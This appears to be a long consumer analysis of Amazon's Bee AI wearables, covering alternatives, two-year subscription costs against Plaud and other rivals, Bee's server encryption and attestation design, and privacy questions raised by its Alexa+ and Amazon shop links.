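A buyer may not need a separate device. There is little reason to get one for online meetings, because software can capture both sides of the conversation directly from the computer. Otter, a transcription service, can send a bot into the meeting, where it appears as an extra participant. HiDock says privacy concerns have led some organisations to restrict such assistants, though it has a commercial reason to stress this because it sells an alternative. Other software works without a bot. Sacra's *Recall.ai becomes live interaction layer*, about a company that supplies technology for meeting bots, names Granola as a note-taking app that doesn't use one. Sacra argues that an app on a computer or phone can replace the bot when the customer only wants a record.

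Phones can also record many in-person meetings. A recording app provides a transcript without another device to buy or charge, and a phone on the table can be closer to the other speakers than a wristband would be. The main drawbacks are that the owner has to remember to start the app, a call may interrupt it, and several hours of recording drain a battery needed for other things. These drawbacks are minor for someone with two meetings a week, but could justify a separate recorder for someone who spends all day with clients.

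For phone calls, the best substitute is the phone's own recorder. Apple added call recording to iPhones with iOS 18.1. Sacra notes that it is available only in some regions, asks for consent and saves recordings in the Notes app. The feature records both sides of the call and keeps the original audio, which Eclipse deletes. Eclipse would still save some effort by putting tasks from calls and other conversations in one list. Hedy also suggests taking the call on a Mac, where its app can capture it live, or putting it on speakerphone and recording with a second device.

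None of these methods would have captured Siegler's conversation at the bar unless he had thought to start recording. A smartwatch could have. It sits as far from the mouth as Frontier does and also has a screen, a speaker and health sensors. Bee once offered an Apple Watch app that recorded conversations and generated reminders and to-do lists, according to iClarified's *Amazon Acquires Bee, an AI Wearable That Records Your Conversations* (2025), so its software did not depend on its own hardware.

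Constant listening drains a watch's battery, which Bee gave as a reason for making a separate device. Most Apple Watches need charging about once a day even without it. Frontier's advantage over a watch therefore depends on how long it can actually listen between charges, which Amazon has not published. For people who don't own a smartwatch, Frontier is a much cheaper way to put a microphone on the wrist. Smartwatch owners would be buying and charging a second device mainly for longer listening. Siegler writes that an upcoming Apple Watch feature sounds very similar to what Bee offers, which would give them even less reason to buy one.

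## What the devices cost over two years

Frontier is cheaper than most smartwatches, but two years of the Bee Pro subscription cost more than twice as much as the device. *Bee unveils two AI note-taking devices* (Low, 2026) calls the hardware "cheap and colorful" but warns that buyers will need the subscription to make the most of it.

### What buyers get without paying again

Bee Basic, the free service, captures conversations, summarises them and keeps the summaries for 14 days. Bee lists no limit on how many hours a Basic user can capture. Bee Pro adds:

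- full transcripts and unlimited storage
- suggested to-dos, daily summaries, templates and insights into long-term patterns
- the desktop app
- links to Gmail, Outlook, calendars, photos, health data, Alexa and Amazon's shop

Rao also lists a chat assistant as a Pro feature. Bee mentions "top AI models" as another, so a weaker model may write the Basic summaries, but Bee's comparison of the two plans does not list models.

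On Basic, Maya would get a summary of her conversation with Tom in the café. It might mention that she has to call Priya, but Bee would not put the call on a to-do list. If the train journey were three weeks away, the summary would be gone before she left. A Basic user who promised to buy dish soap, which is Amazon's own example, would also have to notice the promise in a summary.

Bee Pro has a free 30-day trial, so people have a month of history by the time they decide whether to pay. Bee does not explain in its subscription FAQ what happens to conversations older than 14 days when someone moves down to Basic. Anyone who plans to stop paying should probably export their data first.

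### Two years of Bee

With monthly billing, a Frontier owner who keeps Bee Pro for two years makes 23 payments, because the first month is free. Before sales tax, the totals are:

- Frontier, monthly billing: $74.99 + (23 × $11.99) = $350.76
- Frontier, annual billing: $74.99 + (2 × $99) = $272.99
- Eclipse, monthly billing: $99.99 + (23 × $11.99) = $375.76
- Eclipse, annual billing: $99.99 + (2 × $99) = $297.99

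The annual figures exclude the free month, which would extend the coverage from two payments slightly past two years. Annual billing costs 31% less than twelve monthly payments, so it is cheaper for anyone who uses Pro for at least nine months of the year. A Frontier owner who pays monthly will have spent more on the subscription than on the device by the eighth month.

### What the main rivals charge

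Plaud's plans differ more in transcription minutes than in features. Every plan includes summaries, templates and a desktop app. The free Starter plan transcribes 300 minutes of audio a month. The Pro plan raises that to 1,200 minutes and costs $17.99 a month or $99.99 a year, according to Plaud's plan page. The Unlimited plan costs $239.99 a year.

The table uses list prices and annual billing where the company offers it. A dash marks a price that is unconfirmed.

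| Device | Price | Free service | Two years with cheapest paid plan | Two years with unlimited plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee Frontier | $74.99 | Summaries, kept for 14 days | $272.99 | $272.99 |
| Bee Eclipse | $99.99 | Summaries, kept for 14 days | $297.99 | $297.99 |
| Plaud Note | $159 | 300 minutes a month | $358.98 | $638.98 |
| Plaud NotePin S | $179 | 300 minutes a month | $378.98 | $658.98 |
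| Plaud Note Pro | $189 | 300 minutes a month | $388.98 | $668.98 |
| Plaud One | $249.99 | 300 minutes a month, plus $200 in credits | $449.97 | $729.97 |
| Friend | $249 | Memory of the past 30 days | $489 | — |

Plaud's monthly billing is much more expensive. A Note Pro owner who paid $17.99 a month for two years would spend $620.76 including the device, $270 more than a Frontier owner on Bee's monthly plan.

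List prices overstate what many people pay for Plaud's recorders. Horne found the Note Pro on sale for $159.99 in August 2026, and by 24 November it had fallen to a record low of $150 (Jennings, 2026, *Plaud Note Pro AI voice recorder hits all-time low of $150*). At that price it costs about $50 more than Eclipse, compared with $89 more at list price. Both discounts were on Amazon, which sells Bee's main competitor alongside Bee.

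The two-year cost of the Plaud One earbuds is harder to estimate. Oberoi notes that they need no subscription, but full use of the transcription features "will almost certainly require" one, according to Engadget's *Plaud made earbuds for people who want to record every meeting*. The $200 in credits pays for tasks that Plaud's AI agent does, such as drafting a document. Gizmodo reports that the credits "sit on top" of any subscription, so they do not replace one. A buyer cannot tell how long the $200 will last without knowing how many credits a typical task uses.

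Oberoi also expected owners to pay extra for the 4G connection. Plaud now includes it with the first version, the Explorer Edition, and says it will announce a later plan separately. Few people will have to pay for 4G soon, because Plaud limited the edition to 2,000 units. According to HiConsumption, Plaud's site has since switched to a waitlist, with a wider release due in 2027.

Friend's price has risen from $99 for the first pre-orders in 2024 to $129 when it shipped in 2025 and $249 for the version released in July 2026 (The Gadgeteer, 2026). The new pendant has a speaker, so it can answer aloud (Popa, 2026). Its free service keeps 30 days of memory, and an optional $10 a month extends that. Someone who wants an all-day listener and is satisfied with the free service would pay $174 more for Friend than for Frontier. Friend's free memory lasts about twice as long as Bee's, but people who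 buy Friend for company may not care much about either figure.

Meta's new pendant, the Muse Charm, has cameras as well as voice controls and costs even more, at $299 (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches $299 Muse Charm AI pendant as Zuckerberg expands wearables push*). A Frontier with two years of Bee Pro on annual billing costs $26 less than the Muse Charm alone.

Omi's pendant is the closest in price to Frontier. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) lists it at $89. The article was published ten days after Frontier's launch but still lists the old prices of Bee and Friend, so its price for Omi may also be out of date.

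Some smaller brands charge less than Bee for a subscription. Recolx, which makes an AI recorder, charges $69.99 a year for a plan that adds 1,200 minutes a month, according to Recolx's *What are the differences between the Starter Plan and Pro Plan*. Two years of it cost $58.02 less than two years of Bee Pro. For a buyer who could manage with that many minutes, Recolx would be cheaper than Frontier over two years if the recorder cost under $133.

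### Where Bee stops being the cheaper choice

For someone who needs only recent summaries, Frontier costs less than any other device in the table, however much they use it. A buyer who wants transcripts has to pay for Bee Pro, and which device costs least then depends on how much they record. Bee charges the same for one hour a month as for a hundred, while Plaud charges only after the first five hours.

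Plaud's online shop also sells packs of extra minutes, at $12.99 for 600, $59.99 for 3,000 and $99.99 for 6,000. The next table compares Frontier and annual Bee Pro with a Note Pro at list price plus the cheapest combination of Plaud's packs and plans. The figures are based on the assumptions that Plaud sells packs to people on the free plan and that the minutes do not expire within two years.

| Transcription per month | Frontier with Bee Pro | Plaud Note Pro | Cheaper over two years |
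|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 hours | $272.99 | $189.00 | Plaud, by $83.99 |
| 7.5 hours | $272.99 | $261.98 | Plaud, by $11.01 |
| 10 hours | $272.99 | $314.97 | Bee, by $41.98 |
| 20 hours | $272.99 | $388.98 | Bee, by $115.99 |
| 70 hours | $272.99 | $668.98 | Bee, by $395.99 |

Bee is therefore the cheaper choice only if the owner transcribes more than about seven and a half hours a month, or roughly 20 minutes per working day. For Eclipse, which is the closer match to the Note Pro, the threshold is a little over nine hours. When Plaud discounts the Note Pro to $149.99, the threshold for Frontier rises to about nine and a half hours.

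The last row is close to Korshakov's estimate for a typical Bee wearer, which works out to 2 hours 17 minutes of speech a day. At that rate, a wearer would use up Plaud's 300 free minutes on the third day of the month and the Pro plan's 1,200 on the ninth. A recorder left running all day would probably use the minutes faster, since it would also record the pauses. Plaud's free allowance suits a person with one important meeting a week, but someone who wants all-day listening is better served by Bee's flat fee.

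Some light users could still spend less on Bee by subscribing only when they need it. For example, a student who wants lecture transcripts for four months each year would get one month free and pay for seven over two years. Frontier and the subscription would cost $158.92, about $30 less than a Note Pro at list price. Bee would remain cheaper than the Note Pro for up to nine paid months in two years. However, the student might have to export the transcripts at the end of each term.

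### What owners of the first Bee pay

Pioneer cost $25 less than Frontier, but reports conflict on whether it needed a paid subscription. Notebookcheck wrote at the launch that it did not, but six months later Total Retail's *Amazon Buying AI Wearables Startup Bee* gave the price as $49.99 plus $19 a month. The fee may have been optional, or Bee may have introduced it after the launch and later dropped it. Bee's promise that existing Pioneer owners will keep the features they have "always had, for free" fits an optional fee better than a compulsory one.

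Whether Amazon has made Bee more expensive depends on whether the Pioneer's $19 monthly fee is counted. With the fee, a Pioneer would have cost $505.99 over two years, far more than a Frontier on any plan. Without it, the total was $49.99, and a Frontier owner with annual Bee Pro now pays more than five times as much.

That promise gives people who bought a Pioneer before 15 October 2026 the best deal of any Bee customers and little reason to buy a Frontier. Bee does not say whether they would keep the free features if they switched to a new device.

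### Whether Amazon sells the hardware at a loss

Amazon has often sold devices for little or no profit. Jeff Bezos, its founder, told the BBC in 2012 that the company sold Kindle hardware at cost and aimed to earn money from what owners bought afterwards. Amazon also sold some of its Echo speakers at or below cost, hoping that owners would shop by voice, but many used Alexa mainly for free tasks such as setting timers and checking the weather. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which also includes Kindles and Fire TV sticks, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

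It is unclear whether Amazon prices Bee the same way. An outside engineer could take a Frontier apart and estimate what the components cost, but that would leave out development, shipping and whatever Amazon paid for the startup. The Frontier's price is weak evidence. It is 50% higher than the Pioneer's, which is an odd choice for a company that wants as many users as possible, but the startup may have lost money on every Pioneer, and the new hardware may cost more to make.

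Bee also differs from the early Echo in having a subscription. If Amazon lost $15 on each Frontier, it could recover that from a Pro subscriber in two months, before the app stores' commission and the cost of running the service, but it would never recover it from a customer who stayed on Basic.

The service could cost Amazon more than the hardware does. An Echo processes a request when someone speaks to it, but a Bee left on all day sends hours of conversation to Amazon's servers. At Korshakov's estimate of 830 hours a year, an annual Pro subscription brings in about 12 cents for each hour of speech, and a Basic subscription brings in nothing. Amazon's net cost therefore depends heavily on how many Basic users leave their Bee on all day and how many customers start paying after the free month, and Amazon has not published either number.

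Amazon put the link to its shop only in Bee Pro, so Basic users do not get product recommendations from their conversations. This suggests that Amazon is not repeating the Echo strategy, because a company that sold Frontier at a loss to win shopping orders would have more reason to give that link to everyone.

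## Whether Amazon can read the conversations

A customer who turns down Amazon's shopping suggestions still sends hours of speech to Amazon's servers. Amazon says its staff cannot read any of it. If Bee's system works as one of its engineers describes, an ordinary employee could not look up a customer's conversations. But the servers process those conversations in readable form, and customers must largely take Amazon's word for what happens there.

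### What Amazon promises

Amazon's promise to delete audio after processing does not cover the text Bee produces. Amazon says Bee encrypts transcripts, summaries and to-dos "with keys only you control". The or statement appears on its AI news page, which introduces Bee Private Compute, the server environment that processes Bee's data. Bee says more directly on its home page: "Not even Amazon can access your data unless you choose to share it." Sharing includes connecting Bee to Alexa+ or to Amazon's shop, which users have to opt into.

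Encryption can support the promise about text, because someone who copied Bee's database without the keys would get only scrambled characters. It cannot support the promise about audio, because speech recognition software needs unencrypted sound. The software on the servers determines whether the audio is deleted afterwards.

Bee made the promise about audio when it was a startup. According to SiliconANGLE, Amazon did not promise to keep that policy when it bought the company in July 2025. Amazon did keep the policy, and in January 2026 it described customer-only access to transcripts and summaries as "a new layer of privacy" introduced since the purchase.

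Korshakov, the Bee engineer, said in his 2026 talk that Amazon's purchase of Bee made extra protection necessary. As a startup, Bee rented servers from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which guaranteed that it could not see its customers' data. After the purchase, that guarantee was no longer enough, because Bee also had to keep out its parent company's employees.

### Why the servers need a key

The simplest way to stop a company from reading the data it stores is end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' devices hold the keys. 1Password, a password manager company, calls this the strongest defence but notes that it limits features that process data on a server. Bee's summaries are such a feature, because a language model has to read Maya's transcript to summarise it.

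Bee therefore uses confidential computing, a set of techniques for protecting data while a computer works on it. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this often involves an isolated environment that encrypts data before putting it in memory. The data should then stay private even if an attacker takes over the operating system.

Korshakov's account of Bee's system comes down to five steps:

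1. Maya's phone stores the key. Bee's servers never save a permanent copy.
2. The phone connects to a server and checks what software it is running, and whether that software appears in a public log.
3. If the server passes, the phone sends it the key. The server copies the key to a limited group of similar servers.
4. Bee's software works on Maya's data inside this protected environment, using AI models that Bee runs itself.
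5. The servers' copies of the key expire after seven days.

Bee has no setting to turn the encryption off. This should stop an employee from quietly exempting one customer's account.

Keeping the key on the phone protects Maya if someone steals Bee's database, but it makes her phone a target. Anyone who can unlock the phone can probably open the Bee app and read everything. Malicious software on the phone might also copy the key.

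Korshakov did not explain what happens when a customer loses their phone. If the phone held the only lasting copy of the key, the customer would lose their whole history. If Bee keeps a backup, the safety of that history depends on who can open the backup. Bee's desktop app raises a similar question, since it must get either a key from the phone or readable text from the servers.

### How the phone checks a server

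Attestation, the check in the second step, usually starts with a security chip in the server. As the server starts up, the chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the software's code, and changing even one character of the code produces a different string. The chip combines the fingerprints one after another:

New value = fingerprint of (old value + fingerprint of the next piece of software)

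The final value depends on every piece of software and the order in which it loaded. The chip signs this value, and the phone compares it with the expected value. If someone had added a program that copied transcripts, the values would not match and the phone would not send the key. A well-designed phone app also sends a random number for the chip to include in its signed answer, so that a server running altered software cannot reuse an old answer.

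Bee's version may differ. Korshakov said it was too complicated for his talk and that Bee would publish the details "at some point". It is unclear whether Bee has done so.

Attestation alone would not stop Bee from approving a special version of its software to spy on one customer. The transparency log is meant to prevent this. Bee uses Sigstore, an open-source project that lets developers sign software and record the signatures in a public log. The phone accepts only software that appears in the log, so Bee cannot use such a version without leaving a public trace.

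Logs of this kind combine the fingerprints of their entries in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until a single value represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that value. To prove that one entry is in a log of *n* entries, a server has to supply only about log₂ *n* fingerprints, or 30 for a log with a billion entries. A phone can check that many in a fraction of a second.

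But the log shows only that a version of the software exists. An outsider could see that Bee released a new version on Tuesday, but not whether it fixed a spelling mistake or started saving audio. To find out, they would need the software itself. Korshakov said Bee can give internal and external auditors a copy of anything it has ever deployed, but does not make these copies public. He called the outside auditing firms "high-profile" but did not name them.

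Auditors could also miss a bug that exposes data. To reduce this risk, Bee wrote only about 20,000 lines of its own code, mostly for checking attestations. It used a memory-safe language, which prevents a common type of security flaw. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer could read all of it in about 100 hours. However, Bee's security also depends on far larger programs written by outsiders, including an operating system and AI software.

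### Who can change the software

Bee's developers cannot approve a new version on their own. At least one separate team at Amazon manages the transparency log, and Bee has built that team's signing keys into its apps and servers. Senior employees must also approve changes. Korshakov said this made it "virtually impossible" for his team to get around the controls.

Because the approval process is slow, Bee splits each server's software into two parts. A base image contains the tools that measure everything else the server loads. For each release, Bee adds a manifest, which lists the programs and data for that server, and records the manifest in the log. This lets Bee update its service without rebuilding the base image every time.

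The separation protects customers from a rogue developer, but not necessarily from a decision by Amazon's management, because both teams work for Amazon. Such a decision would leave an entry in the log, but the entry would help Maya only if someone outside Amazon noticed it and understood it.

The phone app may be a weaker point. It holds the key and determines whether a server has passed the check, so a malicious update could make it send the key to any server. Korshakov described controls on Bee's server software but did not say whether they also cover the app. Security researchers can reverse-engineer an app, and app stores generally send everyone the same version, so Amazon would risk being caught if it released such an update.

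### What the seven-day limit achieves

Korshakov said a 24-hour limit might interrupt a long task just because someone had not opened their phone that day, so Bee chose seven days.

The limit mainly protects people who stop using Bee. If Maya stopped wearing her Frontier and deleted the app, then within a week the servers should no longer be able to read her history. If she used it every day, her phone would presumably keep renewing the servers' copies of the key, so they would have a working one nearly all the time.

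The harm from a breach also depends on how much data each key can decrypt. Korshakov spoke of a single key and did not say whether it changes over time. If one key decrypts Maya's whole history, an attacker who took over a server holding that key could read years of transcripts.

Bee limits this danger by not copying keys to the servers that run its AI models. Those servers still receive the text they process, so an attacker who broke into one might read conversations as they passed through, but could not decrypt the stored history without the key.

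### Amazon checks Amazon's servers

The phone can rely on an attestation only if whoever vouches for the chip's signature is trustworthy. Korshakov said Bee uses ordinary EC2 servers, which AWS rents to businesses. In September 2025, AWS introduced a way to verify cryptographically what software an EC2 server is running (AWS, 2025). Customers could already configure a server to lock out their own administrators, but they could not verify that a particular server was configured this way.

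Korshakov did not say whether Bee uses this method. If it does, the signatures ultimately depend on a root certificate in Amazon's name, as AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* explains. Maya's phone would then rely on Amazon to confirm that the company's server was running the software it had approved.

There is some reason to trust Amazon's word. AWS says its operators have no way to access EC2 servers that use its Nitro hardware, and it includes the controls in its service terms. A presentation by AWS (2026) lists a 2023 independent review of Nitro's security claims by NCC, a security firm. Many large businesses also depend on these protections, so Amazon would risk much more than Bee's reputation by forging an attestation.

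This design protects customers less against Amazon itself than against hackers or a nosy employee. Amazon could involve a second company by using processors that produce attestations signed by their manufacturer, such as AMD, but Amazon would still control the buildings and the machines.

### Court orders

Bee's *Privacy Notice* allows Amazon to release account information, including to comply with the law. If Amazon cannot read a user's transcripts, it could give investigators only the user's account details and encrypted text.

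A court might instead order Amazon to change its software so that it captures the text while the servers hold the key. There is a partial precedent from 2016, when the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software to help the bureau get into a locked iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether such orders were lawful. Bee's log would make it harder to carry out such an order in secret, but would not prevent it.

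Investigators could also bypass Amazon by getting a warrant for Maya's phone, and an opponent in a lawsuit might ask a court to make her hand over her transcripts. A user who wants no record of a conversation has to turn Bee off before the conversation starts.

### Amazon's record with voice recordings

In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US government case about Alexa. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and had failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked it to delete their children's data. Amazon denied breaking the law.

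The allegation about transcripts is more relevant to Bee, which deletes audio but keeps text. Bee's encryption could help, because any copy of a transcript that Bee failed to delete becomes unreadable once every copy of its key is gone. But this works only if Bee encrypted that copy too, and it might not have encrypted a transcript accidentally saved in an error log, for example.

Amazon has also used people to improve Alexa. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that thousands of workers around the world listened to and transcribed recordings from Echo speakers. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains how customers can review and delete stored recordings. Bee, by contrast, has no stored recordings for workers to hear if it deletes audio as promised.

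Amazon can also change its privacy options, as it did with the Echo. Until March 2025, owners of some models could have their requests processed on the device and send Amazon only the text. Amazon withdrew this option as it prepared to launch Alexa+, saying the new features needed its cloud's processing power. It said fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the setting. Customers could still choose not to have their recordings saved.

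Bee already processes speech on servers, so its customers have no such option to lose. The equivalent risk for them is that Amazon one day decides a new feature requires storing audio. Amazon could make that change openly, and neither attestation nor a transparency log would prevent it.

### What Ring's encryption reveals about Bee's

Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, has a worse record with staff access. In 2021, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cited reports that Ring had fired employees for watching customers' videos. In a separate case that Ring settled for $5.8 million in 2023, the FTC said that in 2017, the year before Amazon bought Ring, one employee viewed thousands of videos belonging to at least 81 women. Bee's encryption is designed to prevent this kind of abuse.

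Ring began introducing a new default system, Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), in September 2026. Amazon compares it to lending a handyman a house key for as long as a repair takes. According to Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), each camera's encryption key changes every five minutes, and Ring deletes its copy after 24 hours. If a customer later does something that requires Ring to process an older video, the customer's app can lend Ring the key again.

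Campaigners disagree about how much this helps. In *Cold TAKE*, an EFF article, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) acknowledge that it might add a "speed bump" but argue that it falls well short of the privacy people should demand from security cameras. Fight for the Future's campaign page *Ring = ICE* urges people to turn off their Ring cameras, but calls TAKE "a big security improvement" because it limits access by employees and the police.

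In its campaign for end-to-end encryption, EFF argues that a service should not be able to access what its users store on it. That objection also applies to Bee, whose servers can access users' data whenever they hold a key. Ring customers can choose end-to-end encryption if they give up features such as video search. Korshakov described no such choice for Bee, and it would be hard to offer one while its servers transcribe the conversations.

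Bee's time limit is also looser than Ring's. If a Ring customer has 30 days of stored video, about 3% of it is exposed to Ring's servers at any moment, or more if the customer's app has shared older keys. Bee might expose a customer's entire history if a single key opens all of it.

Bee's design appears stronger than Ring's in how it protects decrypted data. Ring keeps its main keys in Nitro Enclaves, AWS's isolated environments, but releases the short-lived video keys to services outside them, which then decrypt the footage. Ring says it is exploring ways to extend the protection to those services. Korshakov says Bee already keeps all readable data inside its protected environment, including while the AI models process it.

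However, Ring has published a detailed technical paper, which lets critics identify weaknesses like this one. Korshakov's talk is too short for anyone to examine Bee's design as closely.

### What Plaud and Apple promise

Plaud takes a more conventional approach. It encrypts recordings in transit and in storage, and advertises compliance with security and privacy standards such as SOC 2 and HIPAA, the US law on health information. It has used AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so customers also have to trust those companies with their text. A SOC 2 audit can show that a company controls which employees see customers' data, but not that access is technically impossible, which is what Bee claims about its own system.

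Plaud's Note Pro stores recordings on the device, so its owner can decide after a meeting whether to upload one for transcription. A lawyer could record a sensitive conversation and never send it to a server. Bee's customers have to make that decision before anyone speaks, because Bee sends audio to its servers as the device captures it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is the closest match to Bee's design. It is a server system for AI tasks that are too demanding for an iPhone. As with Bee, the phone sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log. Apple publishes copies of that software and some of its source code for researchers to inspect, and has offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Apple's servers are meant to delete a request's data as soon as they answer it, while Bee's keep working for days. Like Amazon,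 Apple runs its own servers, so its customers have to trust the company's hardware.

| System | When the servers can read data | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Bee Private Compute | While they hold a key, which expires after seven days unless renewed | Log of software versions; audit material is private |
| Ring with TAKE | For 24 hours, or when the app lends a key | Technical paper |
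| Ring with end-to-end encryption | Never | Technical paper |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | While answering a request | Log, copies of the software and some source code |

Amazon could close much of the gap with Apple by publishing its attestation method and the software behind each log entry, neither of which would require changing how Bee works. Researchers could then check whether that software saves any audio. Shortening how long servers hold a key would be harder, because Bee's assistant is supposed to keep working while the owner's phone is off.

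## Links to Alexa+, Amazon's shop and other companies' phones

Bee's encryption protects a conversation only until the user shares it with another service. In October 2026, Amazon added links to two of its own services, Alexa+ and Amazon.com. Both links are off by default and require Bee Pro. Independent rivals have no shop or voice assistant of this size to connect to, but Bee runs as an app on other companies' phones.

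### Asking Alexa about the day

Frontier has no speaker, so it cannot answer questions aloud. With the Alexa+ link, Maya could ask an Echo speaker in her kitchen, "What are my Bee to-dos?" and hear that she has to call Priya. The question is a sample from Bee's home page. Amazon does not suggest that she could also talk to Alexa through her wristband.

Bee's app shows the same information, so the link helps mainly when her phone is in another room or her hands are wet. The link is also limited by language, since Bee lists 40 languages but Alexa+ was available only in English as of May 2026, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*.

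A household usually shares a kitchen speaker, and it is unclear whether Alexa checks who is asking before it reads out a Bee summary. If it doesn't, a guest could ask what the Bee's owner had been talking about all day. Amazon has dealt with a similar problem for Oura, a ring that measures sleep and heart rate. Amazon's *Manage Your Oura Experience on Alexa+* says that only the main account holder can link a ring, and that Alexa can use voice recognition to personalise its answers.

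### From dish soap to a recommendation

Amazon mentions dish soap when describing Frontier's memory, not the shop, but the link to Amazon.com makes a product recommendation the obvious next step.

If Maya tells Tom she will buy dish soap on the way home, Bee transcribes the sentence, attributes it to her and suggests a to-do. These steps can all run on Bee's protected servers, and a Pro subscriber gets the same suggestion without linking Amazon's shop.

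If Maya has linked Bee to Amazon.com, Bee also has to give the shop enough information to find a product. The words "dish soap" would be enough, because Amazon could look up which brand she bought last time. According to Amazon, recommendations appear on the shop's home page and in Bee's mobile and desktop apps. Maya has to place the order herself.

Bee could choose products for its own apps without sending the shop any information, by searching a copy of the catalogue inside the protected environment. But the shop's servers need at least the name or type of product to select what appears on the home page, so that information must leave Bee. It is unclear whether Bee also sends the sentence, the time or the names of the people present.

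Amazon says the link covers items that users mention. Bee describes it more broadly, as one that "uses insights from your life to suggest shopping items you might need". If Maya complained about sleeping badly, for example, Bee might suggest a pillow. Such guesses can reveal more than a shopping list does. Anyone who shares Maya's computer could see a home page full of baby clothes and learn that she is pregnant, or see a suggested present that she meant as a surprise.

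Maya can easily ignore a bad recommendation, but some may be out of date. If she has already bought a bottle at the corner shop, Bee might keep recommending one.

Reordering household supplies such as dish soap is a weak reason to buy a Bee, because US customers can already do it with Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's shop. Amazon says the assistant can restock paper towels and detergent on a schedule. It can also buy a product automatically when the price falls to a level the customer has set. Bee adds more when a friend recommends a book that the wearer has never searched for, because Amazon would otherwise have no sign that the wearer wanted it.

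### What Amazon can keep

Bee uses Amazon's general privacy notice, which also covers parcel deliveries and cameras in Amazon's physical shops. The notice was last updated in June 2026, before the links existed. It allows Amazon to use personal information to recommend products, choose interest-based adverts and develop generative AI. Bee has promised not to train AI models on its users' data, but it is unclear whether that promise still applies to text once a user has sent it to Alexa or the shop.

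Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) are more detailed. They state that the company retains "Alexa Interactions", which include Alexa's responses. These terms also predate the Bee link, but if they apply to it, Amazon could keep any Bee summary that Alexa reads aloud. That copy would be outside Bee's encrypted store, so the key on Maya's phone would not protect it.

Amazon says in its FAQs that people review "an extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions and may judge whether a response was accurate. A reviewer could therefore see part of a Bee summary, even though Amazon's staff could not open the original.

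Alexa users can delete their history, or have Amazon delete it after 3 or 18 months. If they choose not to save voice recordings, Amazon still keeps the text of their requests for 30 days after the last request in a chat. Deletion covers recordings, transcripts and typed requests, but Amazon says it may keep other records, including products the customer searched for and preferences Alexa has remembered. Amazon does not say whether deletion also removes Alexa's responses, which is where text from Bee would appear.

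Amazon's terms also seem to allow Bee's information to influence advertising, though whether Amazon uses it this way is unknown. In the FAQs, Amazon says that someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels might see or hear adverts for cleaning products. A request based on a Bee to-do could have the same effect. Customers can turn off Amazon's interest-based adverts on Alexa, but they may still get personalised recommendations, and the setting does not cover Amazon's other apps. For the shop link, the privacy notice permits interest-based adverts as long as Amazon does not use information that personally identifies the customer.

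The Oura link is the best clue to what happens when a customer disconnects Bee from Alexa. Amazon says that unlinking an Oura account stops the ring from sharing data with Alexa, but does not say that unlinking deletes the data already shared. If Bee works the same way, the customer would have to delete their Alexa history separately, and some product recommendations based on Bee data might continue after the link is removed.

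Linking Bee to Alexa probably exposes more information than linking it to Amazon's shop, since a meeting summary contains more than a product name. This assumes that Bee sends the shop little besides product names. Amazon could settle the question by publishing what each link transmits and how long each service keeps it.

### The objection to shopping from private talk

In TechRadar's *Amazon's new Bee AI device can turn every conversation into a shopping opportunity*, Eric Hal Schwartz accepts that a device could save people time by remembering appointments and promises. But he calls product recommendations based on private conversations "deeply unsettling".

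With the shop link on, a conversation can cause a product recommendation. When Amazon bought Bee, TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before* noted that people often joke about discussing a product and then seeing it recommended on Amazon, and attributed this mostly to coincidence and forgotten searches.

Amazon responds that nothing reaches its shop unless customers choose to connect it. This is a good response to the charge of secret surveillance. Customers who find the idea creepy can leave the link off and lose only the recommendations.

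It is a weaker answer to the worry that Amazon has a financial interest in what its assistant suggests. If Maya says her drill is broken, a neutral assistant might remind her that Tom offered to lend her his. Amazon earns nothing if she borrows a drill, but it earns money if it sells her one, and brands pay it to promote their products. Nothing suggests that Bee favours purchases in its ordinary to-dos. A reviewer could test this by staging conversations in which borrowing, repairing and buying were all possible, then comparing Bee's suggestions with the link on and off.

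### What Amazon's ownership gives Bee

Amazon can promote Bee in one of the world's largest online shops. It has already used a conversation about Frontier to illustrate Alexa for Shopping on its news site. A startup would have to pay for that kind of exposure.

The advantage is limited because Amazon's shop also sells Plaud's recorders. Amazon makes money when customers buy from other sellers, so hiding Plaud's products would cost it some sales, and it could also bring legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023, alleging among other things that it favoured its own products in search results. Amazon denies breaking the law.

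Alexa gives Bee a large group of potential customers. In January 2026, GeekWire reported that Amazon had more than 600 million Alexa-enabled devices and tens of millions of Alexa+ users. Amazon's *General Questions about Alexa+* lists the assistant as free for members of Prime, the company's paid delivery and entertainment programme, so many Alexa+ users would pay extra only for Bee. If 1% of 20 million Alexa+ users subscribed to Bee Pro at $99 a year, Bee, which as a startup once reported thousands of daily users, would have 200,000 subscribers and $19.8 million in annual sales, a small amount for Amazon.

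Companies that Amazon doesn't own can also connect to Alexa+. Oura's link, for example, lets owners ask Alexa how they slept or have it suggest a workout. GeekWire also lists Sonos speakers, Samsung televisions and BMW cars among the products that work with the assistant. Amazon could offer a similar link to Plaud or another recorder maker, so Bee's advantage would depend on Amazon choosing not to.

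Money and servers may matter more, because Amazon can afford to run the service at a loss for years. Zollo, Bee's co-founder, wrote that the team had shipped four major features in 90 days after joining Amazon. She did not say how fast the team had worked before, so the figure is only weak evidence that Amazon's resources helped. Amazon can also close a product that a startup would have to keep going.

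### An app on other companies' phones

Bee depends on an iPhone or Android phone to connect its hardware to its servers, because few people carry an Amazon tablet all day. Apple and Google control what Bee's app can do on those phones.

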